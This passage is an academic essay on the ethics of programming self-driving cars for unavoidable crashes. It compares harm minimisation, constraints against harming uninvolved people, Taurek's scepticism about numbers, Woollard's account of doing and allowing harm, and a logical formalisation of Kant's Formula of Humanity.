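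Hübner and White object that the argument from self-interest would justify far too much. They compare it with the survival lottery, John Harris's 1975 thought experiment. Everyone in a society receives a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available, a computer draws a number at random, and doctors kill the person who holds it and use the organs. With one donor and five patients, someone equally likely to be any of the six again faces a 1/6 chance of death with the lottery and 5/6 without it, so if ignorance and self-interest justify the swerve, they seem to justify the lottery too.

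A defender of Gogoll and Müller could answer that the lottery uses the donor as a means, whereas the swerve uses nobody. That difference is real, but it has no bearing on an argument from self-interest, since the probabilities are the same either way. Exempting bystanders is also hard to justify by self-interest. Gogoll and Müller leave open in a footnote whether pedestrians belong among the people whose harm the car should minimise. Hübner and White reply that the theory offers no principled way to leave bystanders out, because a person is just as likely to be a bystander as to be anyone else.

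They think the argument ignores the difference between people already involved in an impending crash and people who are not. They offer two grounds for this distinction. One restates Foot's negative and positive duties as rights. A person on the pavement has a negative right not to be killed, while people in the car's path have a positive right to be saved. Negative rights usually take priority, however many people are on each side. On this reading, uninvolved people are those who would be unharmed if the car took no action.

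The other ground comes from a 1976 article by Thomson, which compares the strength of people's claims. In one example, five railway workers know that their track is dangerous and receive extra pay for the risk. The only person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a guarantee of safety. Thomson holds that if the mayor must decide where the trolley goes, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him and the five should die. On the claims reading, a person is uninvolved if they have not entered traffic, can legitimately expect to be safe where they are, and gain nothing from self-driving cars.

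Hübner and White propose that a car may not bring uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths, but should minimise harm among those already involved. They expect other road users to find such a car easier to predict than one that weighs up every possible victim. In a motion planner, their rule would be a hard constraint followed by an optimiser. The German Ethics Commission took a similar position on one point. Under its rule 9, according to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save occupants.

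Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, also advocates a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, but combines them differently. His compulsory settings would prioritise minimising overall damage and forbid discrimination by sex, wealth, age, race and similar factors. This ban limits what the software may consider about a person, but would not by itself stop the car from driving onto the pavement.

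### Who counts as involved

Hübner and White do not choose between the two readings, which lead to different verdicts in the Swerve case. Suppose the one person is a motorist in the next lane. The motorist would be unharmed if the car stayed in its lane, so the rights reading forbids the swerve. But the motorist entered traffic knowingly, so on the claims reading all six people are involved and the car should swerve.

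Hübner and White themselves raise a difficulty for the rights reading. Foot let her tram driver minimise harm because only negative duties conflict in that case. They answer that the designer of an algorithm is arguably more like Thomson's bystander than like the driver. This is doubtful, because the bystander comes across a trolley that somebody else set in motion, whereas the designers built the car and wrote the instructions it follows in either lane.

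It is also unclear what "no action" means for a car, which has to steer just to stay in its lane on a bend. Lawlor, who also opposes swerving, defines the car's path as the course it would take by following the road. This definition is sensible but depends on traffic rules, not on a general distinction between doing and allowing.

Lawlor's own argument openly relies on those rules. In a case he calls Follow the Leader, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs out and clears the lane of an approaching car in time. Five follow her but don't clear it in time, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop. It can hit the five, swerve into the first runner on the otherwise empty far side, or swerve onto the pavement and hit the seventh. Harm minimisation gives no reason to prefer either swerve, yet hitting the person on the pavement seems plainly worse. Lawlor thinks the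 car should not hit the first runner either. She judged the risk correctly, and if cars swerved to save the larger group, the people who ran after her would in effect get her killed.

Lawlor gives two cases in which fault does not decide who should bear the harm. In Freak Wind, a gust blows two pedestrians into the road while a third manages to stay on the pavement. None of the three is at fault, but Lawlor still thinks the car should not mount the pavement. In Pillion Passenger, a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can either hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist who is riding lawfully in the cycle lane. The passenger is as innocent as the cyclist, but Lawlor argues that keeping the passenger safe was the motorcyclist's responsibility, while the car's responsibility is to avoid endangering the cyclist. He also doubts that a car could distinguish someone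 who steps into the road from someone who is pushed.

He concludes that a person is in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. Cars need not do everything possible to protect safe spaces, but they may not drive into one to reduce casualties if this puts somebody there at risk. He counts the inside of a lawfully driven car as a safe space, so the car should not drive off a cliff to avoid five pedestrians who have run into the road. It also should not block a stray vehicle that is heading for people on the pavement if doing so would endanger its own passenger.

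Lawlor's reasons do not always support his rule against swerving. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a pedestrian crossing, and someone is in the next lane, where they should not be. Lawlor lists crossings among the safe spaces, so his reasons favour protecting the five, but his rule protects the person in the next lane.

The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks cars should kill their users before innocent people in the road. In *The Tunnel Problem*, a Uehiro Centre blog post about Millar's case, he notes that people dispute whether a human driver may carry on and kill the child, but few would say she acts wrongly if she hits the wall and dies herself. She can therefore reduce her chance of doing wrong by sacrificing herself, and Crisp applies the same reasoning to cars. But people approve of the driver partly because she gives up her own life, whereas a manufacturer that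 programs the car to hit the wall sacrifices the user's life.

### Whether the numbers count

Everyone discussed so far accepts that five deaths are, other things equal, worse than one. The American philosopher John Taurek (1977) denied this in *Should the numbers count?*, writing that "suffering is not additive in this way" and pointing out that many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. He asks for whom five deaths would be worse, since each of the six people stands to lose only one life. If he could save either five strangers or one, he would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance.

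Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, traces Taurek's view to a contrast between losses to persons, which do not sum, and losses of persons, which would sum only if people were like objects. This brings the view close to Kant's contrast between price and dignity. Sanders replies that numbers are always relevant and can be decisive. He objects that even in a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, Taurek's equal concern would still require a coin toss.

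Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, summarises another of Taurek's arguments, which appeals to what people may do for themselves. If Y could save either his own arm or the life of a stranger, X, Taurek thinks he would be permitted to save the arm. Taurek assumes that an outsider's duty must be the same as Y's, so an outsider need not save X's life either. Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and the outsider could defeat the argument. One obvious difference is that the arm belongs to Y. A car's designers do not risk their own arms in the accident, so they cannot claim whatever permission Y has to favour himself.

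Frances Kamm answered the question "worse for whom?" without adding up losses. It is worse if Ann and Ben both die than if only Ben dies, because it is worse for Ann and better for nobody. Ben's death is as bad as Carl's, so it is also worse if Ann and Ben die than if only Carl dies. Taurek would have to reject the comparison between Ben and Carl, since it assumes a standpoint that belongs to neither of them.

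In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon considered what each person could object to. If a rescuer can save either Ann or Carl, their claims balance. If the rescuer could save Ben along with Ann but still treats the claims as balanced, Ben can complain that his life made no difference, so Scanlon let Ben's claim break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that Ben's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Ann's, which brings back the group claims that Scanlon had tried to avoid.

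Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery in which Ben's presence counts but the larger group is not guaranteed to be saved. Each person has an equal chance of being drawn, and the rescuer saves whoever is drawn along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. The table applies these ideas to the Swerve case, assuming that every collision is fatal.

| Policy | Chance that the one survives | Chance that each of the five survives | Expected deaths |
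|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 1.7 |

Software could run either lottery, but this would make the car less predictable. Lawlor gives lotteries a smaller role in an earlier article, *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006). He thinks numbers count, but the value of tossing a coin can outweigh the value of saving the larger group when the sizes are nearly equal, as with 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

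Another way to avoid adding up losses is to compare people in pairs and minimise the largest loss that any one person suffers. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) illustrates a problem with this method. Suppose policy A gives Tom, Dick and Harriet utilities of 1, 2 and 3, while policy B gives them 3, 1 and 2. Tom loses 2 units if A is chosen, and Dick and Harriet lose 1 unit each if B is chosen, so the method prefers B although both policies contain the same three amounts. If a policy C gives them 2, 3 and 1, the method prefers C to B and A to C, so a planner comparing three paths in this way could find that each is worse than one of the others. Cohen (2014), in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, argues that ignoring numbers also leads to inconsistent choices.

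*Save the Five* offers an argument that Taurek's followers may find harder to reject. A secret die roll has put one of six people on a small island and the other five on a large one, and a rescue ship can reach only one island. For any single person, a rescuer should prefer a plan that saves them if their number did not come up (a 5/6 chance) to one that saves them if it did (a 1/6 chance). Suppose the rescuer can choose a plan separately for each person, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Every combination except the one that sends the ship to the five gives somebody a 1/6 chance when they could have had 5/6 without making anyone else worse off.

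Designers are in much the same position, because they do not know who will be in which group. Taurek himself did not object to a policy of saving the greater number if people with equal claims on a resource agreed to it before knowing where they would be. But he was describing people who had bought the resource together, and pedestrians have not bought a share in the car.

Scepticism about whether numbers matter therefore gives little support to a rule against swerving. Sceptics would toss a coin or allow either choice, and their position is weakest when people set a policy in advance. The case for counting numbers is also limited, because its examples involve deciding whom to rescue. Someone can agree that a ship should go to the five while denying that anyone may kill one person to save them.

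### Kant's premises and the greater number

Some philosophers think that Kant's own premises support maximising. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* mentions that some writers deny he was a deontologist. R. M. Hare asked in a 1993 article whether Kant could have been a utilitarian. He drew on Kant's remark (4:430) that the ends of another person must, as far as possible, also be my ends. If I adopt everyone's ends and they conflict, I have to weigh them impartially, and Hare thought this amounted to a form of utilitarianism. In the Swerve case, six people have the end of staying alive, and swerving fulfils five of those ends.

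In *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), David Cummiskey argues that if rational beings have unconditional value, each person has reason to protect and promote the conditions in which such beings can live and flourish. Sacrificing one person to save five does not deny that person's worth, because each of the five has the same worth. Dignity rules out trading a life for money or pleasure, but on his view it doesn't forbid sacrificing fewer lives to save more. Cummiskey accepts that this can justify killing people who pose no threat, so his principle permits much more than swerving.

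A Kantian can reply that this mistakes what kind of end a person is. At 4:437, Kant says that humanity is an end that already exists, not one to be brought about, and that people must never act against it. Respect for a person then limits how others may pursue their goals, but it does not set the goal of having more people survive. Hare's passage is about an imperfect duty to help others, which does not override perfect duties.

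Cummiskey could answer that Kant also requires people to help one another, so respect must involve more than leaving them alone. But a duty to help need not permit killing in order to help, and the reply from 4:437 is enough to resist the survival lottery. The reply is weaker in the Swerve case, where the designers arguably act against someone whichever lane the car takes.

### Breaking a constraint to prevent more breaches

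Constraints also face a general objection, the paradox of deontology. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes an agent who can prevent two other people from each violating a victim, but only by violating a third victim herself. Most people think she may not do it. But if violations are so bad, it seems odd to forbid one that would result in fewer violations overall.

A common answer is that a constraint applies to each agent's own conduct, so an agent must not kill but has no overriding duty to minimise killings by others. This answer is less convincing for a manufacturer with a large fleet. Suppose a software fault sends one of its cars towards two people on a pavement, and another of its cars could block the first by colliding with it, killing the second car's passenger. If the cars' conduct counts as the manufacturer's own, the manufacturer would be killing one person to avoid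 killing two, so it could not dismiss the two deaths as killings by others.

Another answer focuses on the victim. Kamm argues that if morality allowed people to kill one person to prevent several killings, everyone would have the lower status of someone whom others may sacrifice in this way. On this view, it does not matter who would commit the other killings. A surgeon who has poisoned five patients may not kill a sixth and use the organs to save them, even though she would then have killed one person instead of five. The same reasoning protects the passenger in the second car.

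The paradox is therefore more serious for a fleet if constraints rest on each agent's responsibility for their own acts, but not if they rest on the status of victims. Manufacturers can also recall faulty cars, lower their speed or correct the software, which the agent in Hurley's case cannot do. The paradox arises only where none of these measures would prevent the deaths in time.

### Constraints that give way

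Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, holds that a constraint gives way when enough is at stake. Someone might think it wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to do so to save a city. Suppose a people will die if the car keeps its lane and b uninvolved people will die if it leaves it. A simple version of the view permits leaving the lane only if

a − b ≥ T

where T is the threshold. If T is 1, the permission covers every case where leaving the lane costs fewer lives, as harm minimisation recommends. An absolute constraint corresponds to a threshold that no number can reach. With T set at 50, the Swerve case falls far short, because a − b is only 4.

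A planner could apply this rule as a soft constraint against hitting uninvolved people, which makes the view look like a form of harm minimisation. In a thesis on moderate deontology, Cook argues against Saul Smilansky that the view is still properly deontological, and emphasises that constraints remain primary in it. If software counts saved time or avoided property damage towards the threshold, enough of either could outweigh the constraint. A threshold deontologist would normally count only grave harms.

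The exact threshold is hard to defend. If the threshold T is 50, the car may not kill one person on the pavement to save 50 in the lane, but may do so to save 51. A vague threshold would avoid this abrupt change, but software needs a number or some other definite rule.

For a fleet, threshold deontologists must also decide whether to measure the stakes for each crash or for the whole policy. If a fleet met 100 Swerve cases in a year, always keeping to the lane would kill 500 people and always swerving would kill 100. Swerving would save a net 400 lives, well above a threshold of 50, although no single crash comes close. But a national programme of killing patients for their organs could pass the threshold in the same way, so threshold deontologists who reject that programme have to measure the stakes crash by crash.

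### Agreement and disagreement by case

The table applies harm minimisation and the two readings of Hübner and White's constraint, treating the constraint as absolute. It assumes that everyone hit will die and that the car predicts this with certainty.

| Case | Harm minimisation | Constraint, rights reading | Constraint, claims reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can avoid everyone | Avoid everyone | Avoid everyone | Avoid everyone |
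| One motorist in the lane, five in the next | Keep the lane | Keep the lane | Keep the lane |
| Swerve, all six being motorists | Swerve | Keep the lane | Swerve |
| Five motorists in the lane, one pedestrian on the pavement | Swerve | Keep the lane | Keep the lane |
| Follow the Leader | Hit the first runner or the person on the pavement | Hit the five | Hit the first runner |
| Freak Wind | Hit the person on the pavement | Hit the two in the road | Unclear, since nobody chose to enter the road |
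| Pillion Passenger, if both on the motorcycle would die | Hit the cyclist | Hit the motorcycle | Depends on how far the motorcyclist's fault weakens the claims on that side |
| Microcar | Sacrifice the passenger | Do not sacrifice the passenger | Sacrifice the passenger, if choosing to travel by car makes him involved |
| Tunnel Problem | Indifferent | Hit the child | Hit the wall, if tripping into the road leaves the child uninvolved |

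## Whether a constraint on human agents binds a machine or its makers

The constraints compared so far began as rules for people. In the *Groundwork* (4:412), Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act on its idea of a law, that is, on principles. A car that brakes for a pedestrian follows the laws of physics and the instructions in its software. It has no purposes of its own and therefore no maxims, so neither of Kant's formulas applies to it directly. If anyone has a duty not to kill the one person in the Swerve case, it must be someone who designs, sells, owns or licenses the car.

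### Tonkens's dilemma

Kant also thought that a being has duties only if it could fail to do what is right. A perfectly good will, such as God's, has none, because it already wills whatever the moral law requires (4:414). *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that a robot could therefore be a genuine moral agent only if its builders left it able to behave immorally. The paper argues that nobody could morally want such a robot, and that people want machines that only simulate moral behaviour.

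Ryan Tonkens went further in 2009, arguing that building a Kantian moral machine would itself conflict with Kant's ethics. He was criticizing machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of moral decisions. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White presents the argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense, its rules determine everything it does, and it remains a tool that needs human direction. If they succeed, they have created a being with dignity in order to use it for human purposes, which treats it merely as a means. To treat it as an end as well, people would have to give it rights and a standing like their own, which Tonkens assumed machine ethicists did not want to do. The machine would also be free to act wrongly, whereas he understood the field's aim to be a machine that never does. He concluded that machine ethicists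 should look for another theory to build into their machines.

This depends partly on how Kant understood freedom. Tonkens assumes that for Kant no being with a predetermined will could be free, which some interpreters dispute. White agrees that a machine with a programmed "moral governor" is not autonomous in Kant's sense, but he denies that creating an autonomous machine would be wrong and argues that the categorical imperative requires it. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, hold that robots cannot meet Kant's standards of moral agency. They add that people may prevent robots from becoming moral persons, because the intention behind doing so is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

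Today's self-driving cars are not free in Kant's sense, and their makers are not trying to make them so. Tonkens's objection to creating an artificial person therefore does not count against giving a car a hard constraint, such as a ban on driving onto the pavement. The car would conform to a duty without acting from duty. Kant thought that only acts done from duty have moral worth, but the pedestrian on the pavement is equally safe either way. Legal duties do not require any particular motive, so Ava Thomas Wright proposes coding those instead.

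### Machines that may do what people may not

If a machine has no duties, a constraint might not restrict what it may do. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves explored this idea in a 2017 chapter, *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*. The philosopher Fiona Woollard (2023) reports in *The New Trolley Problem* that they place autonomous machines on a continuum from intentional human acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, closer to the disasters. They argue that an agent must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason, and that this requires beliefs or desires, which in turn require conscious experience. Machines lack conscious experience for now, so nobody can praise or blame them, although the results of their behaviour can still be good or bad. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves therefore argue that the world would be best if machines behaved like consequentialists who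 maximise the good.

The premise about consciousness is open to challenge. Christian List, whose view Woollard also discusses, compares machines with companies, which can have beliefs and goals even though being a company does not feel like anything. He thinks engineers could feasibly design a car that makes moral judgements and bears responsibility for them. If he is right, constraints could apply to such a car much as they do to a person.

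Even granting the premise, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves do not conclude that people should always build consequentialist machines. They imagine a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha, and find it hard to see how designing and deploying it could be less wrong than killing her oneself. The programmer breaks a duty even if the machine's behaviour does not.

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, make an exception for some cases of uncertainty. In their example, killing one person to cure any number of headaches might be wrong, yet it might be permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent risk of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. Both can be true if the constraint against harming weakens faster than the reason to help as the probability falls. Since a car will very rarely face a conflict between rights and good results, its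 programmers might be allowed to ignore the constraint.

Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming and reasons to help differ in this way. They also point out that the argument would cover a single car but not a fleet. If each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of them will is

0.9999¹⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045%

On average, about ten of the cars would get into one. A manufacturer cannot treat that as a remote possibility.

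Francis and Karhu nevertheless think that programmers may sometimes make a machine do what a person may not. In their main example, three unconscious patients have a disease that will kill two of them and spare the third, and each is equally likely to be spared. A drug would kill the patient who would have survived and cure the other two. A doctor who knew which patient was safe would be killing a healthy person by giving the drug, and most people would object. But if someone programs a medical robot to give the drug, and does so before anybody knows which patient is safe, each patient's risk of death falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Francis and Karhu argue that this is permissible, even though the victim's identity will be known by the time the robot acts.

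Johann Frick's test would forbid using a robot to give the drug. It permits a procedure only if what the procedure requires at every stage can be justified to each person at that time, and it counts a programmed machine's behaviour as a stage because the machine stands in for a human agent. Francis and Karhu reply that when the robot gives the drug, there may be no human act left to justify. In their view, people have to justify programming and deploying the robot, and both happened when every patient stood to gain.

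This gives some support to programming a car to swerve, because designers also decide before anyone knows who will be in the road. But road users often do not have equal chances, as the three patients do. Francis and Karhu claim only that a benefit to everyone beforehand provides some justification, and they leave open how much it can justify.

### Woollard's account of doing harm

Even if makers must answer for a car's behaviour, we still have to decide whether the car does harm or merely allows it. Woollard approaches the distinction through two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In Push, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can move it only by pushing it down a slope where Victor is trapped. Bob pushes it, and it crushes Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path,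 but the delay would kill him, so he drives on and Victor dies. In both cases Victor dies, and Bob would have died if he had acted otherwise. Woollard judges that Bob may drive on in Non-Interpose but may not push the boulder in Push.

On her analysis, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A substantial fact can be part of the sequence that produces an outcome, rather than just a condition for the sequence to continue. Most substantial facts are positive (something is the case), but a negative fact can also be substantial if it contradicts something people take for granted about the world. In Push, Bob pushes the boulder, which rolls and hits Victor, and these facts are all positive. In Non-Interpose, Bob's only connection with the death is that his car was not in the boulder's path. This is a negative fact about something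 that belongs to Bob, so the chain is broken and he merely allows Victor to die.

Woollard defends the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing harm by asking what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop is not really mine if others may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type out strangers' work on it whenever they would gain more than I would lose. The same is true of a person's body. Constraints against doing harm protect people from what Woollard calls causal imposition, in which someone else's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to them. Permissions to allow harm protect people from normative imposition, in which someone else's needs oblige them to make their body or property available to that person. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard accepts that people must sometimes make substantial sacrifices in an emergency.

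Some defences of the distinction appeal only to the victim and others only to the agent, but Woollard's defence appeals to both. This makes it useful for thinking about cars, because replacing a driver with software changes the agent but not the victim, whose body still belongs to them.

### Harm done through a car

People do not usually think that rain or lightning violates anyone's rights, so a constraint protects the pedestrian only if a self-driving car differs from the weather in some relevant way. Woollard compares two further cases to argue that it does. In Hospital Trolley, a trolley is taking a patient to hospital, and one person is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the delay will kill the patient. If the driver continues, the trolley will crush the trapped person. Hospital Driverless Car is the same except that a self-driving car is carrying the patient along a road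 too narrow for it to swerve.

Woollard thinks that the vehicle must stop in both cases. One person dies either way, so minimising harm gives no reason to prefer stopping. She concludes that the best explanation is a constraint against doing harm, and that this constraint must apply in some form to self-driving cars. The judgement seems to hold even when stopping would lead to more deaths. Francis and Karhu cite a variation by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill in which a community fits its ambulances with an automatic system that prevents them from stopping for a pedestrian if more patients on board would die as a result. Most people would think this wrong, although the system would save lives.

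Woollard points out in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that the trolley driver may kill the person on the track without moving their body. People treat the vehicle as an extension of the driver's body, so the driver does what the vehicle does. Warren Quinn had instead thought that someone does harm through an object if they control it and intend what it does, as when a person lets a train run over someone on the track to reach five others in time. Woollard objects that a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and chooses not to stop it, because he wants his enemy hurt, has both control and intention but only allows the harm. A driver who freezes while the car skids into a pedestrian has no such intention, yet still does harm.

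Nobody has quite the same relationship to a self-driving car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard therefore thinks that how the distinction applies to these cars depends on three unsettled questions. The first is how people conceive of the car's behaviour. They could treat it as the conduct of some human being, or adopt a convention of treating the car itself as an agent. She regards either as a legitimate extension of existing practice, and notes that the rule about ordinary cars may also rest partly on convention.

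The second is the kind of car that companies build and people use. Nyholm argues that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, they should regard it as working under their supervision, much as a subordinate does. A car that nobody could adjust or switch off would not fit this description.

The third is what society expects of programmers, manufacturers and owners as a condition of putting such cars on the road. This affects permissions to allow harm more than constraints against doing it, and it leads Woollard to disagree with Keeling about a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. Keeling thought it would be too demanding to require the self-driving car to accelerate into the motorcyclist. Woollard replies that if the car were empty, nobody would have to let others use their body, and the car has no body of its own in the relevant sense. The programmers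 have to decide how the car will respond anyway, so programming it to intervene need not demand more of them than programming it not to. If people generally agreed that intervening was permissible, and the law protected those responsible, a country could require empty cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using its roads. Woollard sets aside whether hitting the motorcyclist is permissible at all.

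This changes if the car has a passenger and could save the crowd only by placing itself and the passenger in the way. The passenger would not have to do anything, so the usual complaint about excessive demands does not quite apply. Woollard says the permission to allow harm then becomes a constraint against harming the passenger, because others would be using the object that encloses the passenger's body. This gives a reason not to sacrifice the passenger in the Microcar case even if the designers do not use the passenger as a means. The constraint would also protect a passenger whose own car could turn into a wall to spare a child, unless a difference in responsibility for the danger outweighs it.

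### Keeping the lane as an act or an omission

A motion planner scores staying in the lane as one of several candidate paths, and the car follows that path only if the planner selects it. The planner has no separate state for doing nothing, which gives little support to the view that staying in the lane is an omission. If it were an omission, a rule against swerving would be easy to justify, because the car would merely allow the five to die by staying in the lane and would do harm only if it swerved.

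Engineers could instead make lane-keeping the default and add an emergency module that can order a swerve. If the car then hit the five, it would be natural to say that the module "did not intervene". But this difference in program structure cannot matter much morally, because two cars could run the two designs and behave identically in every situation. Someone building a formal model has a similar choice, and can turn lane-keeping into an act by giving it a maxim of its own.

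Woollard's analysis gives the same result without relying on details of the software. The car moves forward and strikes five people, and these are positive facts. If the car's behaviour counts as somebody's conduct, an unbroken chain connects that conduct to the deaths, just as in Hospital Driverless Car. If continuing were an omission in the Swerve case, it would also be an omission when the car crushes the trapped pedestrian, and we would need some other explanation of why the car must stop. So both options in the Swerve case are ways of doing harm, and the distinction between doing and allowing does not favour staying in the lane.

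Other reasons might still favour the rule, such as the stronger claims of uninvolved people or the predictability that Hübner and White emphasise, but they would have to justify it without relying on the idea that a car staying in its lane does nothing.

The distinction between causing and allowing deaths does apply when the danger comes from something other than the car. If Keeling's self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, and the car is connected with their deaths only in that it was not in the way. Gurney's safety system likewise only allows deaths if it leaves the human driver in control. A human-driven car and a fully automated car can therefore follow the same path into the same five people, but the software allows the deaths in the first case and causes them in the second.

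### Who does the harm

A chain of positive facts also leads from the manufacturer of an ordinary car to every crash the car is in, yet people say the driver did the harm, so the chain alone does not show who is responsible for a self-driving car's behaviour. The main candidates are the maker, the owner and the regulator.

The maker is the party most like a driver, because it decides how the car will respond to a blocked lane, puts the car on sale and can usually change the software afterwards. On Foot's view, if the maker is like her tram driver, who will kill somebody on either track, it may program the swerve, at least as far as the duty not to kill is concerned. It must leave the car on course if it is instead like Thomson's bystander, who would only be letting the five die by doing nothing.

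Hübner and White's comparison of the designer with the bystander fails in the Swerve case, where the maker's own product is the threat. Being absent from the car does not make the maker a bystander, since a man who drove Foot's tram by remote control would still kill the people it hit. Unlike the driver, the maker decides before any particular person is in danger. That may give the maker the kind of justification that Francis and Karhu describe, but it does not mean the maker merely allows the eventual deaths.

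The comparison has to be made case by case. When a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd, the maker of a nearby self-driving car is like the bystander, because its car can rescue people from a danger it did not create. A manufacturer could therefore consistently program its cars to swerve away from the larger group in their own path while forbidding them to hit one person to stop someone else's vehicle.

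Owners send the car onto the road and benefit from the trip, but they usually have no say in how it responds to an emergency. Antti Kauppinen argues that users are nevertheless responsible for creating the risk, as drivers are, and that cars should therefore shift danger from outsiders to the people inside. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but suggests that it may matter indirectly, by making it reasonable to count the user as doing harm when the car does. An owner who could choose between a setting that protects passengers and one that protects pedestrians would be much more responsible for the result.

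A regulator that leaves the choice to manufacturers is closest to the bystander, since it could prevent some deaths by intervening in a danger that others create. The comparison is harder to make for a regulator that orders every car to swerve. The manufacturer can then lawfully only comply or stop selling cars, so the state largely decides whom the car hits. The manufacturer is still not released from every constraint, just as an official order would not justify building the machine that kills Agatha.

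### Cars that learn their behaviour

All of this assumes that somebody decided what the car would do. Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that machine learning complicates this assumption. Programmers specify each step of a traditional program, but in machine learning they supply examples of good and bad outputs, and a training process produces the procedure that connects inputs with outputs. Basl and Behrends compare this to teaching a dog to sit, which a trainer does with treats and repetition because nobody can wire the dog's brain by hand. Engineers may find no rule about swerving in a trained network, even though the network will steer the car one way or another when the lane is blocked.

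Engineers could put crash scenarios into the training data and mark the desired response. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about whether to do this. One wants to train only on ordinary driving, because crashes are rare and practising for them might make the car worse at avoiding them. The other thinks the car must do the right thing in a crash, however rare crashes are. If both want to save as many lives as possible and the first is right about the effects of training, they should leave crash scenarios out, even if the resulting car sometimes veers into five people instead of one. Following a principle supported by a trolley case can therefore mean building a car that gives the "wrong" answer in that case. In a later chapter, *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, Behrends and Basl (2022) still allow that trolley cases can help identify considerations that programmers should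 take seriously when they plan the training.

The car's behaviour can still be morally assessed when no explicit rule governs it. Basl and Behrends themselves insist that decisions about training are ethical decisions, and people make those decisions for reasons. "I will leave crash scenarios out of training in order to prevent more crashes" is a maxim, and so is "I will leave them out in order to save money". Kant's tests can apply to either, even though the network itself has no maxim.

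Engineers can also observe what the trained car does. If simulations show that it mounts the pavement whenever a lorry blocks its lane, and the company sells it anyway, the company has accepted that behaviour much as if someone had written it into the code. It may not have intended the behaviour, but neither did the driver who froze during the skid. A company that ran no such simulations could not excuse itself by saying that it never chose whom the car would hit, because it chose to sell the car without testing how it would behave.

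The programmers' argument poses a harder problem for defenders of constraints than for people who want to minimise harm. Someone who counts only deaths can accept a car that behaves badly in a few crashes if it has far fewer crashes overall. That trade is harder to accept for someone who holds that a car must never drive onto an occupied pavement, and no amount of training can guarantee that a network will never do so. Defenders of constraints could require a separate check that rejects any such path before the car follows it, or accept a small enough probability of a violation.

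## Writing Kant's two tests as logic

Software can apply a constraint only if it is written in a form that a computer can check. Researchers have tried to write Kant's two formulas this way, each separately. For the Formula of Humanity, they list each action's effects and purpose, and a program checks whether the action treats anyone merely as a means. For the Formula of Universal Law, they assume that everyone acts on a given maxim, and the maxim is wrong if a contradiction follows.

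### A causal model of the Formula of Humanity

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) describes a situation with a "Kantian causal agency model". The model has eight components, and each of its variables is either true or false. The table shows the components for Thomson's Bystander case, in which the action is pulling a lever.

| Component | What it contains | In the trolley case |
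|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | pull |
| B | Background conditions outside the agent's control | none |
| C | Consequences | survive1 to survive6 |
| F | Equations stating when each consequence occurs | survive1 to survive5 := pull; survive6 := not pull |
| G | The goals of each action | for pull: survive1 to survive5 |
| P | The people who matter morally | person1 to person6 |
| K | Whom each action or consequence affects, and whether for better or worse | surviving affects each person positively, not surviving negatively |
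| W | The situations to test, each with exactly one action true | pull is true |

The sign ":=" means that the variable on the left is true exactly when the expression on the right is true. The equations must not be circular, so the program can start from the chosen action and work out every consequence in order.

Lindner and Bentzen then define causation. One fact is a but-for cause of another if both are true and forcing the first to be false would make the second false too. Pulling the lever is a but-for cause of person 1's survival, because survive1 is false without the pull. It is also a but-for cause of person 6's death.

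An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects them negatively. For treating someone as a means, Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions:

- Reading 1: the action causes something that affects the person, and this in turn causes one of the action's goals.
- Reading 2: the action causes something that affects the person, whether or not it contributes to a goal.

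An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. For every person p in P, this condition is

Means(p) → End(p)

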